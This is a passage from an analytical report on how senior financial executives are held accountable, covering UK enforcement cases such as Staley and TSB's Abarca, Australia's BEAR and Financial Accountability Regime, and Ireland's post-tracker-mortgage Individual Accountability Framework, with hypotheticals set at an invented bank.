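| Kadi Kanizi, executive director of Vector Wealth | Failed to ensure that investors received proper risk warnings | £20,000 and a ban |

Staley's first case was an early test of the regime at a major bank. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters raising concerns about a senior recruit, and Staley tried to have the bank's security staff identify the author. The regulators decided in 2018 that he had broken the rule requiring due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

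His second case concerned Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In October 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter, approved by Staley, saying that he did not have a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank. Both statements were misleading. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to the regulators' decisions. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban, agreeing that he had acted without integrity, but cut the fine to about £1.1 million, mostly to account for deferred pay that he never received.

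Both cases depended on what Staley personally did or approved. They required a rule about integrity, care or openness with the regulator, but not a responsibilities map. The FSA could have brought similar cases under its old Statements of Principle.

Hunter's case is closer to what the Commission had in mind. Wyelands belonged to the steel businessman Sanjeev Gupta and lent heavily to companies connected with him. The PRA had already censured the bank over failures that included breaking the large exposure limits, which cap lending to one group of borrowers. It then held Hunter, the chief executive, accountable for how he had run the bank.

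### Carlos Abarca and the reasonable-steps test

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its IT systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform built by SABIS, Sabadell's IT company. It moved most of its systems and customer data over one weekend in April 2018. Customers then had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and some could not make card payments. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve. The Bank of England announced in December 2022 that the FCA had fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA had fined it £18.9 million.

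Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca for breaching Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 between March 2016 and April 2018 (*Final Notice*, 2023). According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first UK case for breach of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules. The case is also a useful test of the duty of responsibility, because its facts seem to satisfy every element.

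The PRA had found that TSB managed its outsourcing to SABIS badly, so the firm had committed a breach. Abarca held SMF18 throughout, and his statement of responsibilities covered IT and the design and management of the migration. He shared responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but unlike Okoro and Reid at Calder, the two had a clear split, and SABIS was on his side of it. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank.

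It is less clear whether Abarca took reasonable steps. TSB had delayed the migration once, in September 2017, and he was instrumental in that decision. External consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme. TSB had a detailed system in which each executive answered questions about readiness and stored the evidence. The PRA accepted that Abarca believed throughout that TSB would not migrate until it was ready, and it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

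The PRA nevertheless found that he had not done enough in response to the warnings he had. In October 2017 he and other executives reported problems with the services TSB had already moved, including slow recovery from faults. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest. In a report the same month, the chief risk officer warned the board that TSB could not see the full risks of the service from SABIS, which relied on 85 subcontractors. In February 2018 SABIS's system for managing those subcontractors was still incomplete.

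In April, Abarca asked SABIS for written assurance that the platform was ready. On 4 April SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers for confirmations. It received three by 5 April, and wrote to Abarca that day. Some tests had not yet been run, and all but one of the suppliers' confirmations had caveats about unfinished work. Abarca did not ask whether SABIS had examined these confirmations critically, or get an updated letter before he vouched for SABIS on 17 April.

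The board relied on Abarca's assurance about SABIS, which took up one paragraph in a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. The paragraph ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers included neither SABIS's letter nor its caveats. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, although the PRA did not make that part of its findings.

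Measured against the FCA's list, Abarca's main failure was to accept information without checking or challenging it, despite signs that he should. A competent person in his job would probably have asked SABIS which tests were outstanding, obtained the suppliers' confirmations, and told the board about the caveats. Abarca already knew when he received the letter that some tests were unfinished, so none of these steps required hindsight.

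It is less certain that these steps would have prevented the disruption. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and further letters from suppliers might not have revealed them. The PRA still found that his failings contributed to the disruption. Neither the Conduct Rule nor the duty requires proof that the steps he did not take would have worked.

The PRA set the fine at 15% of his £777,357 income for the tax year before the migration, or £116,600, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 for early settlement. He paid a little over a tenth of that year's income, and TSB paid almost 600 times as much as he did.

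The regime covered Abarca because he held the SMF18 function. If the regulators abolish that function, a more senior executive could answer for IT at a bank like TSB. That executive would be harder to discipline, since they could argue that they had delegated oversight of the supplier to a competent specialist and reasonably relied on him.

### Cases since May 2026

In late May 2026, a legal review on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, reported that there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility. It also said that, at least in the public's perception, the SMCR had not noticeably increased enforcement against individuals.

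In June the FCA announced its decision to fine Fuenmayor £99,600 for not telling it that an American regulator was investigating him and later suspended him, or that the Venezuelan authorities had frozen his bank accounts. The FCA learned of the frozen accounts from an article in Spanish. Mondaq's *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings* reports that the FCA relied on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, the duty to disclose, and an older Statement of Principle. The FCA found him negligent but still fit to work in finance. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Silence Isn't Golden* (2026), he has gone to the Upper Tribunal, arguing among other things that the matter was not important enough to disclose and that he was not negligent. The findings against him are provisional until the Tribunal decides.

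The cases against Taylor and Toni in August were about dishonesty. The FCA's *CEO banned for false and misleading statements* records that both broke Individual Conduct Rule 1, which requires integrity. Taylor had falsely claimed to own bonds worth about €200 million in order to buy a UK bank and, later, Reading Football Club.

The two Vector Wealth cases in September are harder to classify. A disqualified director secretly controlled the firm and used its authorised status to sell high-risk bonds, on which investors lost an estimated £4 million. Dawkins, the chief executive, was paid £6,000 a year for an hour's work a month and let the director write to the FCA in his name. The FCA found Dawkins dishonest. Kanizi, the only other senior manager, told the FCA that he was really a senior sales manager and disputed his statement of responsibilities. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory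 Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) concludes from his case that misunderstanding such a statement is no defence.

Kanizi's case comes closest to enforcing the duty, because the FCA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to inform himself about the business or to stop the director's unchecked control. Those findings would fit the Conduct Rules equally well, and the law firm does not present the case as a first use of the duty, so Mondaq's finding probably still holds. Either way, the case shows that the FCA can use a statement of responsibilities to hold an executive to his role even if he later tries to narrow it, as Kanizi did.

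### Why the duty has gone unused

One explanation is that cases under the duty are hard to prove. The regulator has to prove that the firm committed a breach and that the manager's steps were inadequate. A wealthy executive with good lawyers can dispute both points for years, and Staley's second case lasted almost six years from the letter to the judgment. However, the PRA had to show much the same about Abarca's steps under the Conduct Rules, and it obtained a settlement. The difficulty of proof may explain why there are so few cases about bad management, but it does not explain why regulators used a different rule when they had such a case.

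Regulators' preference for other routes fits the record better. In 2023 the PRA had a proven breach by TSB, a clear statement of responsibilities and a manager willing to settle, but it used a Conduct Rule instead of the duty. The penalties were the same and the rule was simpler, so it had little reason to use the duty. The reversed burden of proof would have given regulators a strong reason to choose the duty, but Parliament removed it. If regulators do prefer other routes, the lack of cases under the duty is weak evidence of how strictly they treat senior managers. The Conduct Rule cases are better evidence, though there are few of them too.

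Deterrence could also explain the small number of cases, because senior managers may now be taking reasonable steps, leaving regulators with nobody to punish. But there would also be few cases if nobody enforced the law. Firms have continued to break rules in areas with named managers, as TSB did, although a bank can break a rule even when its manager has acted reasonably.

The only available count of investigations is from April 2022, when the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people covered by the SMCR. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* predicted more fines within one to two years. Far fewer than 47 penalties have been published since then. Many investigations end without action, and an investigation into a senior manager need not be about how they ran their area. Still, the count suggests that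 the FCA was investigating a fair number of individuals, which it did not do at HBOS, and that most of its investigations did not lead to a public penalty.

Six of the nine cases in the table were mainly about what the person did, wrote or concealed. The other three, against Abarca, Hunter and Kanizi, were mainly about how they managed the area they were responsible for. Their employers were a mid-sized bank, a small bank and a small investment firm. None of the cases led to a penalty for an executive at one of the largest banks over a failure in the division they ran, although that was the problem the Commission had set out to solve.

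The FCA has proposed changes that would increase its fines on individuals. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA signals tougher approach to individual fines in enforcement shake-up*, the proposals in its June 2026 consultation would clarify how it counts deferred pay and state explicitly that it can increase fines for wealthy people in line with their income and assets. At present it normally starts from a percentage of the person's income, up to 40%. The Upper Tribunal has cut several of the FCA's recent fines, including one in February 2026 from £311,762 to £265,071. Larger fines would strengthen the deterrent only if executives also thought a case was likely.

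## Australia's move from the banking regime to the Financial Accountability Regime

Australian financial executives owe a duty much like the one in the UK's Conduct Rules. A UK regulator can fine a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps, but an Australian regulator can fine an executive only for knowingly taking part in the firm's own breach. It can still ban an executive who breaches the duty from senior posts across the industry, and the firm must cut that executive's bonus. The regime began with banks in 2018 and now also covers insurers and pension trustees.

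### How BEAR worked

The Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) started for the four major banks on 1 July 2018 and for other deposit-taking institutions a year later, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' guide *How the new Banking Executive Accountability Regime laws will affect board directors* (2018). The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, ran BEAR alone.

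Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Banking Executive Accountability and Related Measures) Act 2018* defined accountable persons mainly by what they did. A bank had to register anyone whose position gave them "actual or effective" senior executive responsibility for the bank, or for a substantial part of its group. The word "effective" covered people who ran a business without formally heading it. Anna Marsh, who runs retail lending at the invented Calder Bank, would have met this test without a catch-all category such as SMF18. The Act also listed ten responsibilities that automatically made their holder accountable: sitting on the board, running the whole bank, and senior executive responsibility for finance, risk, operations, IT, internal audit, compliance, human resources or anti-money laundering.

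The bank declared that a candidate was suitable, and APRA had to register them within 14 days of receiving a complete application, without vetting them itself. The UK's proposal to replace approval with notification for some senior roles would bring the UK closer to this system.

The bank had to take reasonable steps to run its business honestly and carefully, to be open with APRA, and to protect its "prudential standing", meaning its financial soundness and its reputation for soundness. The responsibilities of its accountable persons had to cover every part of the group, which is the Australian version of the UK rule against gaps. The bank also had to send APRA an accountability statement for each person and an accountability map of the whole group, report any change within 14 days, and defer part of each accountable person's bonus for four years.

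Accountable persons had to act with honesty, integrity, skill, care and diligence, deal openly with APRA, and take reasonable steps to prevent damage to the bank's prudential standing. Under the Act, reasonable steps included suitable governance and risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. Unlike the FCA's longer list, this one was part of the statute.

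A large bank that broke these rules could be fined up to one million penalty units (the unit in which Australian law sets fines), then worth A$210 million. The limit was a quarter of that for a medium bank and a twentieth for a small one. The Act's penalty provision did not apply to individuals. If an accountable person breached their duty, the bank's own pay policy had to reduce their bonus in proportion to the breach, if necessary to zero. The bank could not indemnify them against the consequences or buy insurance for them, except for legal costs. APRA could also disqualify them itself. Before BEAR, APRA had to ask the Federal Court to remove a director or senior manager, according to a comparison of the old and new law by Treasury (2019), the Australian finance ministry.

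BEAR did little about the mistreatment of customers. If a bank charged thousands of customers a small unlawful fee for years, an executive who failed to notice might have breached the duty of care. But the court could fine the bank only if the breach related to prudential matters, and small fees rarely threaten a large bank's soundness. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices conduct towards customers and markets, had no powers under BEAR. The regime covered insurers and pension funds only if they belonged to a bank's group.

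### The Westpac investigation

In November 2019 AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering laws, sued Westpac, one of the four major banks, over more than 23 million alleged breaches. Most of them were late reports of international transfers. AUSTRAC also alleged that Westpac had failed to monitor customers whose payments to South-East Asia fitted known patterns of child exploitation. Within a week the chief executive, Brian Hartzer, had resigned and the chairman, Lindsay Maxsted, had brought forward his retirement.

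In December APRA began to investigate whether Westpac or its accountable persons had breached BEAR or other parts of the Banking Act. It also raised the bank's extra capital requirement by A$500 million, to A$1 billion. Westpac settled with AUSTRAC in 2020 for A$1.3 billion, then the largest civil penalty in Australian history. At the end of that year it gave APRA a court-enforceable undertaking to repair its risk governance. APRA closed its investigation in March 2021 without taking action against the bank or any executive under BEAR.

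Timing probably explains part of this. Most of the late reports dated from 2013 to 2018, and BEAR imposed no duties before July 2018. APRA could have judged executives on how quickly they dealt with the problem after that date, but that is a narrower question than who let it develop. Westpac had to assign anti-money laundering, one of the ten listed responsibilities, to a registered person, so the lack of a named executive does not explain the outcome.

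The case shows that a regulator can respond forcefully to a bank without using its accountability regime. The extra capital requirement and the undertaking applied to Westpac as a whole, and its shareholders paid the A$1.3 billion. Hartzer lost his job because of pressure on the bank, not because of a finding by APRA.

APRA also used BEAR in its ordinary supervision. In December 2020 it published a review of how three of the largest banks had implemented the regime that included examples of better practice for the rest of the industry, according to APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)* web page.

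### From the royal commission to the 2023 Act

While BEAR was starting, a royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, was holding hearings on misconduct by banks, insurers, pension funds and financial advisers. Much of the evidence concerned the treatment of customers, including by firms that had charged for advice they never gave. The commission's final report in 2019 recommended extending rules modelled on BEAR to every firm that APRA supervises. It also recommended that APRA and ASIC run the wider regime together, with APRA responsible for soundness and ASIC for consumer protection and market conduct. In its response on 4 February 2019, the government promised to extend the regime (Treasury, 2021).

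The new law took more than four years, and one of the main disputes was whether executives should face fines. In January 2020 the government proposed personal penalties of up to about A$1 million, but the bill it introduced in October 2021 left them out. Alan Kirkland, then head of the consumer group Choice, told a Senate committee that the omission shocked him, according to MPA's *Lawbreaking bankers need to pay up*. That bill lapsed, and a new government introduced another in 2022. Zhou (2022) reported in *Bills Digest No. 18, 2022–23*, a briefing for members of parliament, that some stakeholders thought the regime an unnecessary burden while others thought its gaps would make it ineffective.

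In November 2022 the Greens announced that they had secured fines of up to A$1.1 million for bankers who breached their obligations (Australian Greens' *Greens Secure Million-Dollar Fines for Bankers*), but those fines did not become law. The government reintroduced the Financial Accountability Regime bill in March 2023, and Parliament passed it that September without further amendments, despite a long debate about individual liability (law firm Clayton Utz's *The Financial Accountability Regime is finally here*).

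Australia's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* created the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR). It replaced BEAR for banks on 15 March 2024 and began covering insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees on 15 March 2025. It now covers about 4,500 accountable persons. APRA can still act on BEAR breaches that occurred before the change.

### What changed between the two regimes

| Obligation or power | BEAR | FAR |
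|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Banks and other deposit-takers | Also insurers, superannuation trustees and the licensed holding companies of banks and insurers |
| Regulator | APRA | APRA and ASIC |
| Firm's general duty | Reasonable steps to act honestly and carefully, be open with APRA and protect prudential standing | The same, with openness owed to both regulators |
| Executive's duty | Honesty, care, openness, and reasonable steps to protect the bank's prudential standing | The same, plus reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of listed financial laws |
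| Reasonable steps | Controls, safeguards on delegation, procedures for fixing problems | The same, plus appropriate action on actual or suspected non-compliance |
| Shared responsibilities | Holders owe the duty jointly | Each holder owes the duty as if solely responsible |
| Registration | Within 14 days of a complete application | Within 21 days |
| Unregistered stand-ins | 28 days | 90 days |
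| Statements and maps | All banks; report any change within 14 days | Larger firms only; report material changes within 30 days |
| Reporting breaches | When the bank becomes aware of one | When the firm has reasonable grounds to believe there is one |
| Bonuses | Four-year deferral, with amounts depending on the bank's size and the person's role | Four-year deferral of at least 40% for all accountable persons, except for small amounts |
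| Maximum fine for a firm | 50,000 to 1 million penalty units, by size of bank, for prudential breaches only | The greatest of 50,000 units, three times the benefit from the breach, and 10% of turnover (capped at 2.5 million units) |
| Insurance against consequences | Banned for banks and accountable persons | Banned for firms only, where another company in the group provides it |

The new duty to prevent material breaches of the law was the main response to the royal commission. The duty covers listed statutes, including those on consumer credit, financial services, insurance and superannuation, so an executive whose division overcharges customers can now breach it even if the bank remains financially sound. The list does not name the money-laundering statute at issue in the Westpac case, but a similar case might still fall under the duty if the courts read the listed phrase "financial services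 law" widely enough. Otherwise the regulators would have to rely on the duties to take care and to protect the firm's prudential standing.

The rule on shared responsibilities affects the defence that everyone took part in a decision. Under BEAR, two co-heads of a division owed their duty jointly, which left room for argument about how much each had to do. Under FAR, each must do what a sole head would have done. The UK regulators presume something similar when people share a function, but Australia puts the rule in the Act. If neither of two executives is responsible for an area, as happened with Calder's arrears team, the regulators would still have to proceed against the firm.

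Penalties for firms came to cover more types of breach, but they did not always become larger. At the 2023 penalty unit value of A$313, a large bank's maximum fine under BEAR would have been A$313 million. FAR's turnover test gives a higher maximum only for banks with annual turnover above about A$3.1 billion, which include the four major banks. Unless it had profited heavily from the breach, a medium bank with a turnover of A$500 million would face a maximum of A$50 million under FAR, compared with about A$78 million under BEAR. However, BEAR's higher limit applied only to prudential breaches.

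Smaller firms have less paperwork than before, because only "enhanced" firms must file accountability statements and maps. The threshold is A$20 billion in total assets for banks, A$10 billion for general and life insurers, A$3 billion for health insurers and A$30 billion for superannuation trustees. If one firm in a group is enhanced, the others are too. Smaller firms must still allocate every responsibility, but APRA and ASIC only encourage them to document the allocation. If one of them fails, the regulators may have to reconstruct who was responsible for what, as the FSA would have had to do at HBOS.

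An accountable person at a larger firm must sign a declaration that their accountability statement is accurate and that they understand their obligations. The declaration would make it harder for an executive to claim, as Kadi Kanizi did at Vector Wealth, that the statement described a job they did not really do.

### Whether the regulators can fine an executive

Secondary sources disagree about personal penalties, partly because some describe earlier versions of the bill. Bright Law's *Financial Sector Reform package delayed* quotes clause 83(3) of one such version, which set a maximum of 5,000 penalty units, then worth A$1.11 million, for a person other than a company. Section 83(3) of the final Act has the same wording, so readers can easily conclude that an accountable person who breaches their duty can be fined that much. The September 2026 edition of *Financial Accountability Regime*,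 APRA and ASIC's guidance for firms, adds to the confusion by citing this subsection as the source of the maximum penalty "for an accountable person".

Section 80 of the Act imposes a civil penalty for failing to meet an obligation, but only on an accountable entity, meaning the firm. A note to section 83 confirms that individuals can incur a civil penalty only under section 81, which covers people who aid, induce or conspire in a firm's breach, or who are knowingly concerned in it. An accountable person who fails to take reasonable steps has therefore broken the law but cannot be fined for that failure alone. The law firm Hall & Wilcox reaches the same conclusion in *What is the new Financial Accountability Regime*. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, put the maximum penalty for individuals who help with a breach at A$1.565 million in 2023. A court can go higher if it can work out what the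 breach was worth, up to three times that value.

A regulator suing a firm generally does not have to prove anyone's state of mind, but Parliament made an exception for section 81, so an executive can be fined only if they knew of the firm's failure. Suppose Calder were an Australian bank and its payments skipped the money-laundering checks for six weeks. If Ruth Reid, the executive responsible for financial crime, never learned of the problem because she asked too few questions, the regulators could not fine her. If David Okoro knew that the checks had stopped and let the payments continue, he could face a fine for being knowingly concerned in Calder's failure. Ignorance, an excuse the UK's Parliamentary Commission had wanted to remove, still protects an Australian executive from a fine but not from a ban.

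The Act also dropped BEAR's rule against insuring executives. Its remaining ban covers only a group company indemnifying or insuring the firm. Other laws may still restrict such insurance for individuals, and a firm still cannot hand back a bonus that its policy required it to cut. The Act creates no right to sue, so customers gain no new way to pursue an executive.

### Disqualification

Because fines are so limited, disqualification is the main penalty regulators can impose on an executive for poor management. APRA and ASIC must be satisfied that the person breached their obligations seriously enough to justify a ban. They can set the ban's length and apply it to one firm, a class of firms or all of them. A firm that lets a disqualified person continue as an accountable person commits an offence.

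The regulators can disqualify an executive without going to court. They must notify the executive and the firm, consider any submissions, and allow at least seven days before the ban takes effect. The executive then has 21 days to ask for a review, which either the original decision-maker or an uninvolved official of at least equal rank must carry out. After that, the executive can appeal to an independent tribunal. If a firm has an ASIC licence, APRA and ASIC must agree on a disqualification, although each can sue for civil penalties by itself. Requiring agreement prevents contradictory decisions but lets either regulator block a ban.

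Investigators can examine an executive under oath in private, and the executive cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might be incriminating. If the executive claims protection before answering, prosecutors generally cannot use the answer in a criminal trial, but it can still be used in deciding on a ban. These powers partly ease the problem of proof that had led the UK to try reversing the burden.

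A ban can cost a well-paid executive far more than A$1.5 million, so the lack of fines does not make the regime lenient. It does make moderate failings harder to deal with. In the UK, the PRA could fine Carlos Abarca of TSB without banning him. In a similar case, APRA and ASIC would have to choose between a ban (perhaps a short one), an enforceable undertaking, and leaving the matter to the firm. The firm must cut the executive's bonus if they breached their duty, but it also decides whether there was a breach and how much to deduct. A board that approved the same decision has a reason to be generous.

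The regulators can also tell a firm to reallocate responsibilities among its executives. Gilbert + Tobin says this power is for exceptional circumstances, to limit prudential risk or the risk of serious breaches of financial law. The power lets the regulators move a responsibility away from an unsuitable executive without ending that person's career.

It is hard to judge how strictly the regulators apply these powers. In their September 2026 guidance, they explain the powers without citing a case in which they used them, and say they may deal with some breaches through ordinary supervision. They can also order a firm to keep a direction secret. Published cases would therefore show only part of what they do, although bans are recorded in the register of accountable persons, which the regulators may publish.

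### The 2026 changes

In 2026 APRA and ASIC proposed to reduce the reporting that FAR requires. ASIC (2026) expects the changes to affect all firms under the regime and to halve the number of updates to accountability maps. The regulators plan to finalise the changes by the end of 2026 and apply them from early 2027. Kirkland, who had criticised the lack of fines when he was a consumer advocate and was by then an ASIC commissioner, said the proposals would not undermine accountability standards.

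One proposal would abolish "key functions", a list of activities that the regulators consider especially important. A firm must record in the register which accountable persons look after each function that applies to it. The earlier edition of APRA and ASIC's guidance explained that the list helped them check whether a firm had spread accountability properly across its operations. It never created new duties. The regulators would lose little information about large firms, whose accountability statements and maps contain much of the same information. They would know less about smaller firms, which file neither document, but the register would still record the responsibilities that make each person accountable.

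Accountability maps would also no longer have to show who reports directly to each accountable person, though they would still show the accountable persons, their areas and whom they report to. Firms would not have to update their maps whenever a middle manager moves. But the maps would omit the people to whom executives delegate most of their work, which can matter when an investigator asks whether the executives supervised that work properly.

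The third proposal would raise the threshold for reporting changes. The Act already requires larger firms to report only material changes to statements and maps, so the threshold depends largely on how the regulators interpret "material". Their September guidance treats a change as material if the document no longer reflects how the firm works. Changing who an executive reports to is material, and so is changing a person's role from "ensure" to "oversight", because "oversight" suggests a weaker responsibility. Renaming a business unit is not material if the work and the person responsible stay the same, and the firm can include the new name in its next update.

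APRA (2026) said these changes would keep the benefits of clear accountability while reducing administrative work. The duties, the requirement to cover every part of the business, the bonus rules and the power to disqualify would remain. APRA is also consulting on ending reports under its older "fit and proper" rules, and ASIC planned to ask for less evidence of competence from about 2,000 licensed firms.

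The government plans to go further, which would require amending the Act. Under reforms announced in its 2026–27 budget, firms would provide accountability statements and maps only when a regulator asked for them, and would have more time to register people. The UK has proposed the same change, which raises the same concern about evidence. The concern may be greater in Australia, because regulators there do not approve executives before they start and often first learn the details of a new executive's job from the statement filed with the application.

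## Irish rules on individuals after the tracker mortgage scandal

Ireland passed its accountability regime after its banks overcharged tens of thousands of mortgage customers, some of them for years. The regulator, the Central Bank of Ireland, could sanction the people who ran those banks only if it proved they had taken part in their bank's breach. Since 2023 it has been able to act against individuals for their own failings, though it has had trouble getting the courts to approve its decisions.

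### How customers lost their trackers

The interest rate on a tracker mortgage is a published rate, usually the main rate of the European Central Bank (ECB), plus a fixed margin. Trackers became popular in Ireland between 2003 and 2008. When interest rates rose from 2006, many borrowers switched to a fixed rate for a few years, and some had contracts that entitled them to return to a tracker afterwards.

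In 2008 the lenders' own borrowing costs rose and stopped moving with the ECB rate, so they all withdrew trackers for new customers. Some also failed to give existing customers the trackers they were owed. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Tracker Mortgage Examination Final Report* (2019) illustrates this with a customer called Mary, whose contract promised her a tracker at the end of every fixed period. When her second fixed period ended in 2009, her lender put her on its standard variable rate of 4% instead. She later received an offer of €41,232.

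Another customer, Luke, had unclear paperwork that could reasonably have led him to expect a tracker rate. From 2011 he paid 3.25% interest instead of the 2.1% tracker rate, which added €2,875 a year on a loan of €250,000. He also lost his job in 2011, and he sold his home in early 2014 after the lender judged his mortgage unsustainable. On the tracker rate, he would have qualified for a longer-term repayment arrangement and kept the house.

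In 2015 the Central Bank ordered every lender that had ever offered tracker mortgages to check its accounts. The lenders identified about 13,000 affected accounts. Each lender's board was responsible for making its review thorough, but the Central Bank challenged the reviews and got the lenders to add another 20,000. Including 7,100 cases settled earlier, the total was about 40,100 accounts by the end of May 2019. By then lenders had paid €683 million in redress and compensation, and customers had lost 99 homes and 216 buy-to-let properties. The record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2022), gives later totals of about 42,000 customers and €737 million.

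The Central Bank fined Springboard Mortgages €4.5 million in 2016 and its parent, Permanent TSB, €21 million in May 2019, then its largest fine on any firm. At the time, the Central Bank was still investigating the other main lenders and looking at what individuals had done.

### The participation link

Before the new law, the Central Bank had to prove first that a firm had broken a rule, and then that the individual had participated in that breach while "concerned in the management" of the firm. This requirement is called the participation link.

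The link still allowed regulators to punish executives who took an active part in wrongdoing. *Live Updates*, a site that summarises regulators' announcements, records a 13-year disqualification for Philip Smith, former chief executive of RSA Insurance Ireland. He had admitted his role in setting aside too little money for large claims. Executives who had only failed to look for wrongdoing were much less likely to be punished. A bank could take thousands of customers off their trackers through a system default, a standard letter and a self-serving reading of the contracts, without any senior person deciding to break a rule.

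The Central Bank pursued David Guinane, a former chief of Permanent TSB, over his part in the tracker scandal. An inquiry sanctioned him, but he won his appeal in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Guinane wins on Central Bank fine* (2026). The next day, The Irish Times' *Fresh blow to Central Bank's post-crisis oversight* (2026) questioned whether the regulator would now complete cases against other individuals, and suggested that any bankers still under investigation would be encouraged.

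Guinane's appeal is not a test of the new law, because section 92 of the 2023 Act keeps the participation test for conduct before the change took effect. The bankers who ran the lenders when Mary and Luke lost their trackers therefore cannot be held to the new duties for what they did then.

### The 2018 review of behaviour and culture

While the lenders were still working out compensation, the finance minister asked the Central Bank of Ireland to report on the culture of the five main retail banks (AIB, Bank of Ireland, KBC, Permanent TSB and Ulster Bank). The Central Bank's *Building a consumer focused culture* says that the banks' conduct during the examination had raised doubts about their current culture as well as their past. Some had taken a legalistic approach to customers and made initial compensation offers far below what the regulator expected.

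The Central Bank carried out the review with the Dutch central bank, which had more experience of culture supervision. The reviewers concentrated on each bank's executive team, and Credit Connect's *Consumer-focused cultures remain underdeveloped in Irish retail banks* (2018) described the result as a snapshot of the main decision-makers. All five banks had recently taken steps to give more weight to customers' interests, but all still had "a distance to travel". *No more wilful blindness, much more individual accountability*, a commentary by the lawyer Ciaran Walker, noted the report's concern that leadership in some banks was too "command and control".

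The Central Bank of Ireland set out its response in *Consumer-focused cultures remain underdeveloped at Irish retail banks* (2018). It required each bank to submit an action plan, which supervisors would check over several years, and asked for legislation to create an Individual Accountability Framework (IAF). It argued that clearer responsibilities at the top would help to produce a better culture.

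The idea for the Irish regime predates the review, which PA Consulting treats as its origin. The Central Bank had made the same recommendations to Ireland's Law Reform Commission in January 2018, six months before it published the review. The findings made the case for the law more urgent, but they could not show that weak personal accountability had caused the banks' poor culture, because all five banks worked under the same Irish rules on individuals.

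### What the 2023 Act changed

Ireland's government published its bill in July 2022, and the president signed it on 9 March 2023. The law firm Arthur Cox's *IAF/SEAR* (2023) notes that the bill's four main elements had not changed since the Central Bank proposed them in 2018.

Irish law already had a list of "controlled functions", jobs ranging from customer adviser to director, whose holders must be fit and proper. The most senior are "pre-approval controlled functions", which nobody can take up without the Central Bank's consent. The *Central Bank (Individual Accountability Framework) Act 2023* imposes duties on people in both groups. It also lets the Central Bank hold an inquiry into whether a person has broken a rule, without having to show that they took part in a firm's breach. The Central Bank can still pursue people for taking part in a firm's breach.

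| Ground | Whom it covers | What the Central Bank must show |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Anyone in a controlled function | The firm broke a rule and the person took part |
| Common conduct standards | Anyone in a controlled function | The person did not take reasonable steps to meet standards of honesty, care, cooperation with regulators, fair treatment of customers and market conduct |
| Additional conduct standards | Holders of pre-approval functions and others with significant influence over the firm | The person did not take reasonable steps to ensure that the business was well controlled and lawful, that tasks were delegated properly, and that the Central Bank heard what it would expect to hear |
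| Duty of responsibility | Holders of pre-approval functions with responsibility for part of a firm covered by SEAR | The person did not take reasonable steps to keep that part of the firm from breaking the rules |

The Central Bank must prove each ground on the balance of probabilities. Several of the common standards seem well suited to cases like the tracker scandal. Staff must correct mistakes that affect customers and tell those customers promptly. They must also act appropriately in collective decisions and make sure those decisions are properly informed, which weakens the excuse that everyone agreed.

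The Irish duty of responsibility resembles the UK's, but a UK regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, whereas the Irish section only requires the executive to take reasonable steps to avoid a breach. Read literally, the section means an executive could fail in the duty even if the firm happened to break no rule, though the Central Bank would have little reason to bring such a case. The duty also overlaps with the additional conduct standard on running a lawful business. That standard covers many more firms, so the Irish duty could end up as little used as the UK one.

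When judging what was reasonable, the Central Bank must consider the size and complexity of the business, the firm's controls, and how far the person could influence these. It looks at both the knowledge someone in that job should have and the knowledge the person actually had. A former IT specialist who misses an obvious systems fault could therefore find it harder to defend themselves than a colleague with a background in sales.

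The Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) is the part of the framework that assigns responsibilities. Some, which the Act calls inherent, come automatically with a job. A firm must allocate others from the Central Bank's list, and must assign any part of its business not yet covered to the holder of a pre-approval function. The firm records all these responsibilities in statements of responsibilities and a map, as in the UK.

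A firm also cannot let anyone perform a controlled function without certifying that the person meets the standards of fitness and probity, and it must withdraw the certificate if it is no longer satisfied of this. The rule covers executives as well as the staff below them, so it is wider than UK certification.

The framework's conduct standards came into force first, and SEAR followed in July 2024, for executives only. McCann FitzGerald's *Individual Accountability* records that SEAR began to apply to non-executive directors and chairs on 1 July 2025.

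### The same mis-selling under both laws

Suppose Calder were an Irish bank whose branches sell insurance that repays a loan if the borrower is made redundant. They also sell it to self-employed customers, who can never claim on it. Anna Marsh, who runs retail lending, approved a bonus for each policy sold and left the sales script to her deputy. Complaints triple over two years. She receives a monthly report showing the increase but never asks why.

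Under the old law, the Central Bank would first have to prove that Calder broke the rules on selling, and the script would probably be enough. It would then have to prove that Marsh participated in the breach, although she did not write the script and did not know that the policy excluded these customers. It could argue that she participated by approving the bonus, but Marsh would reply that paying staff to sell a lawful product breaks no rule. The case against the deputy would be easier, but only if the deputy was senior enough to count as concerned in Calder's management. The most likely outcome is a fine for Calder, which its shareholders would bear.

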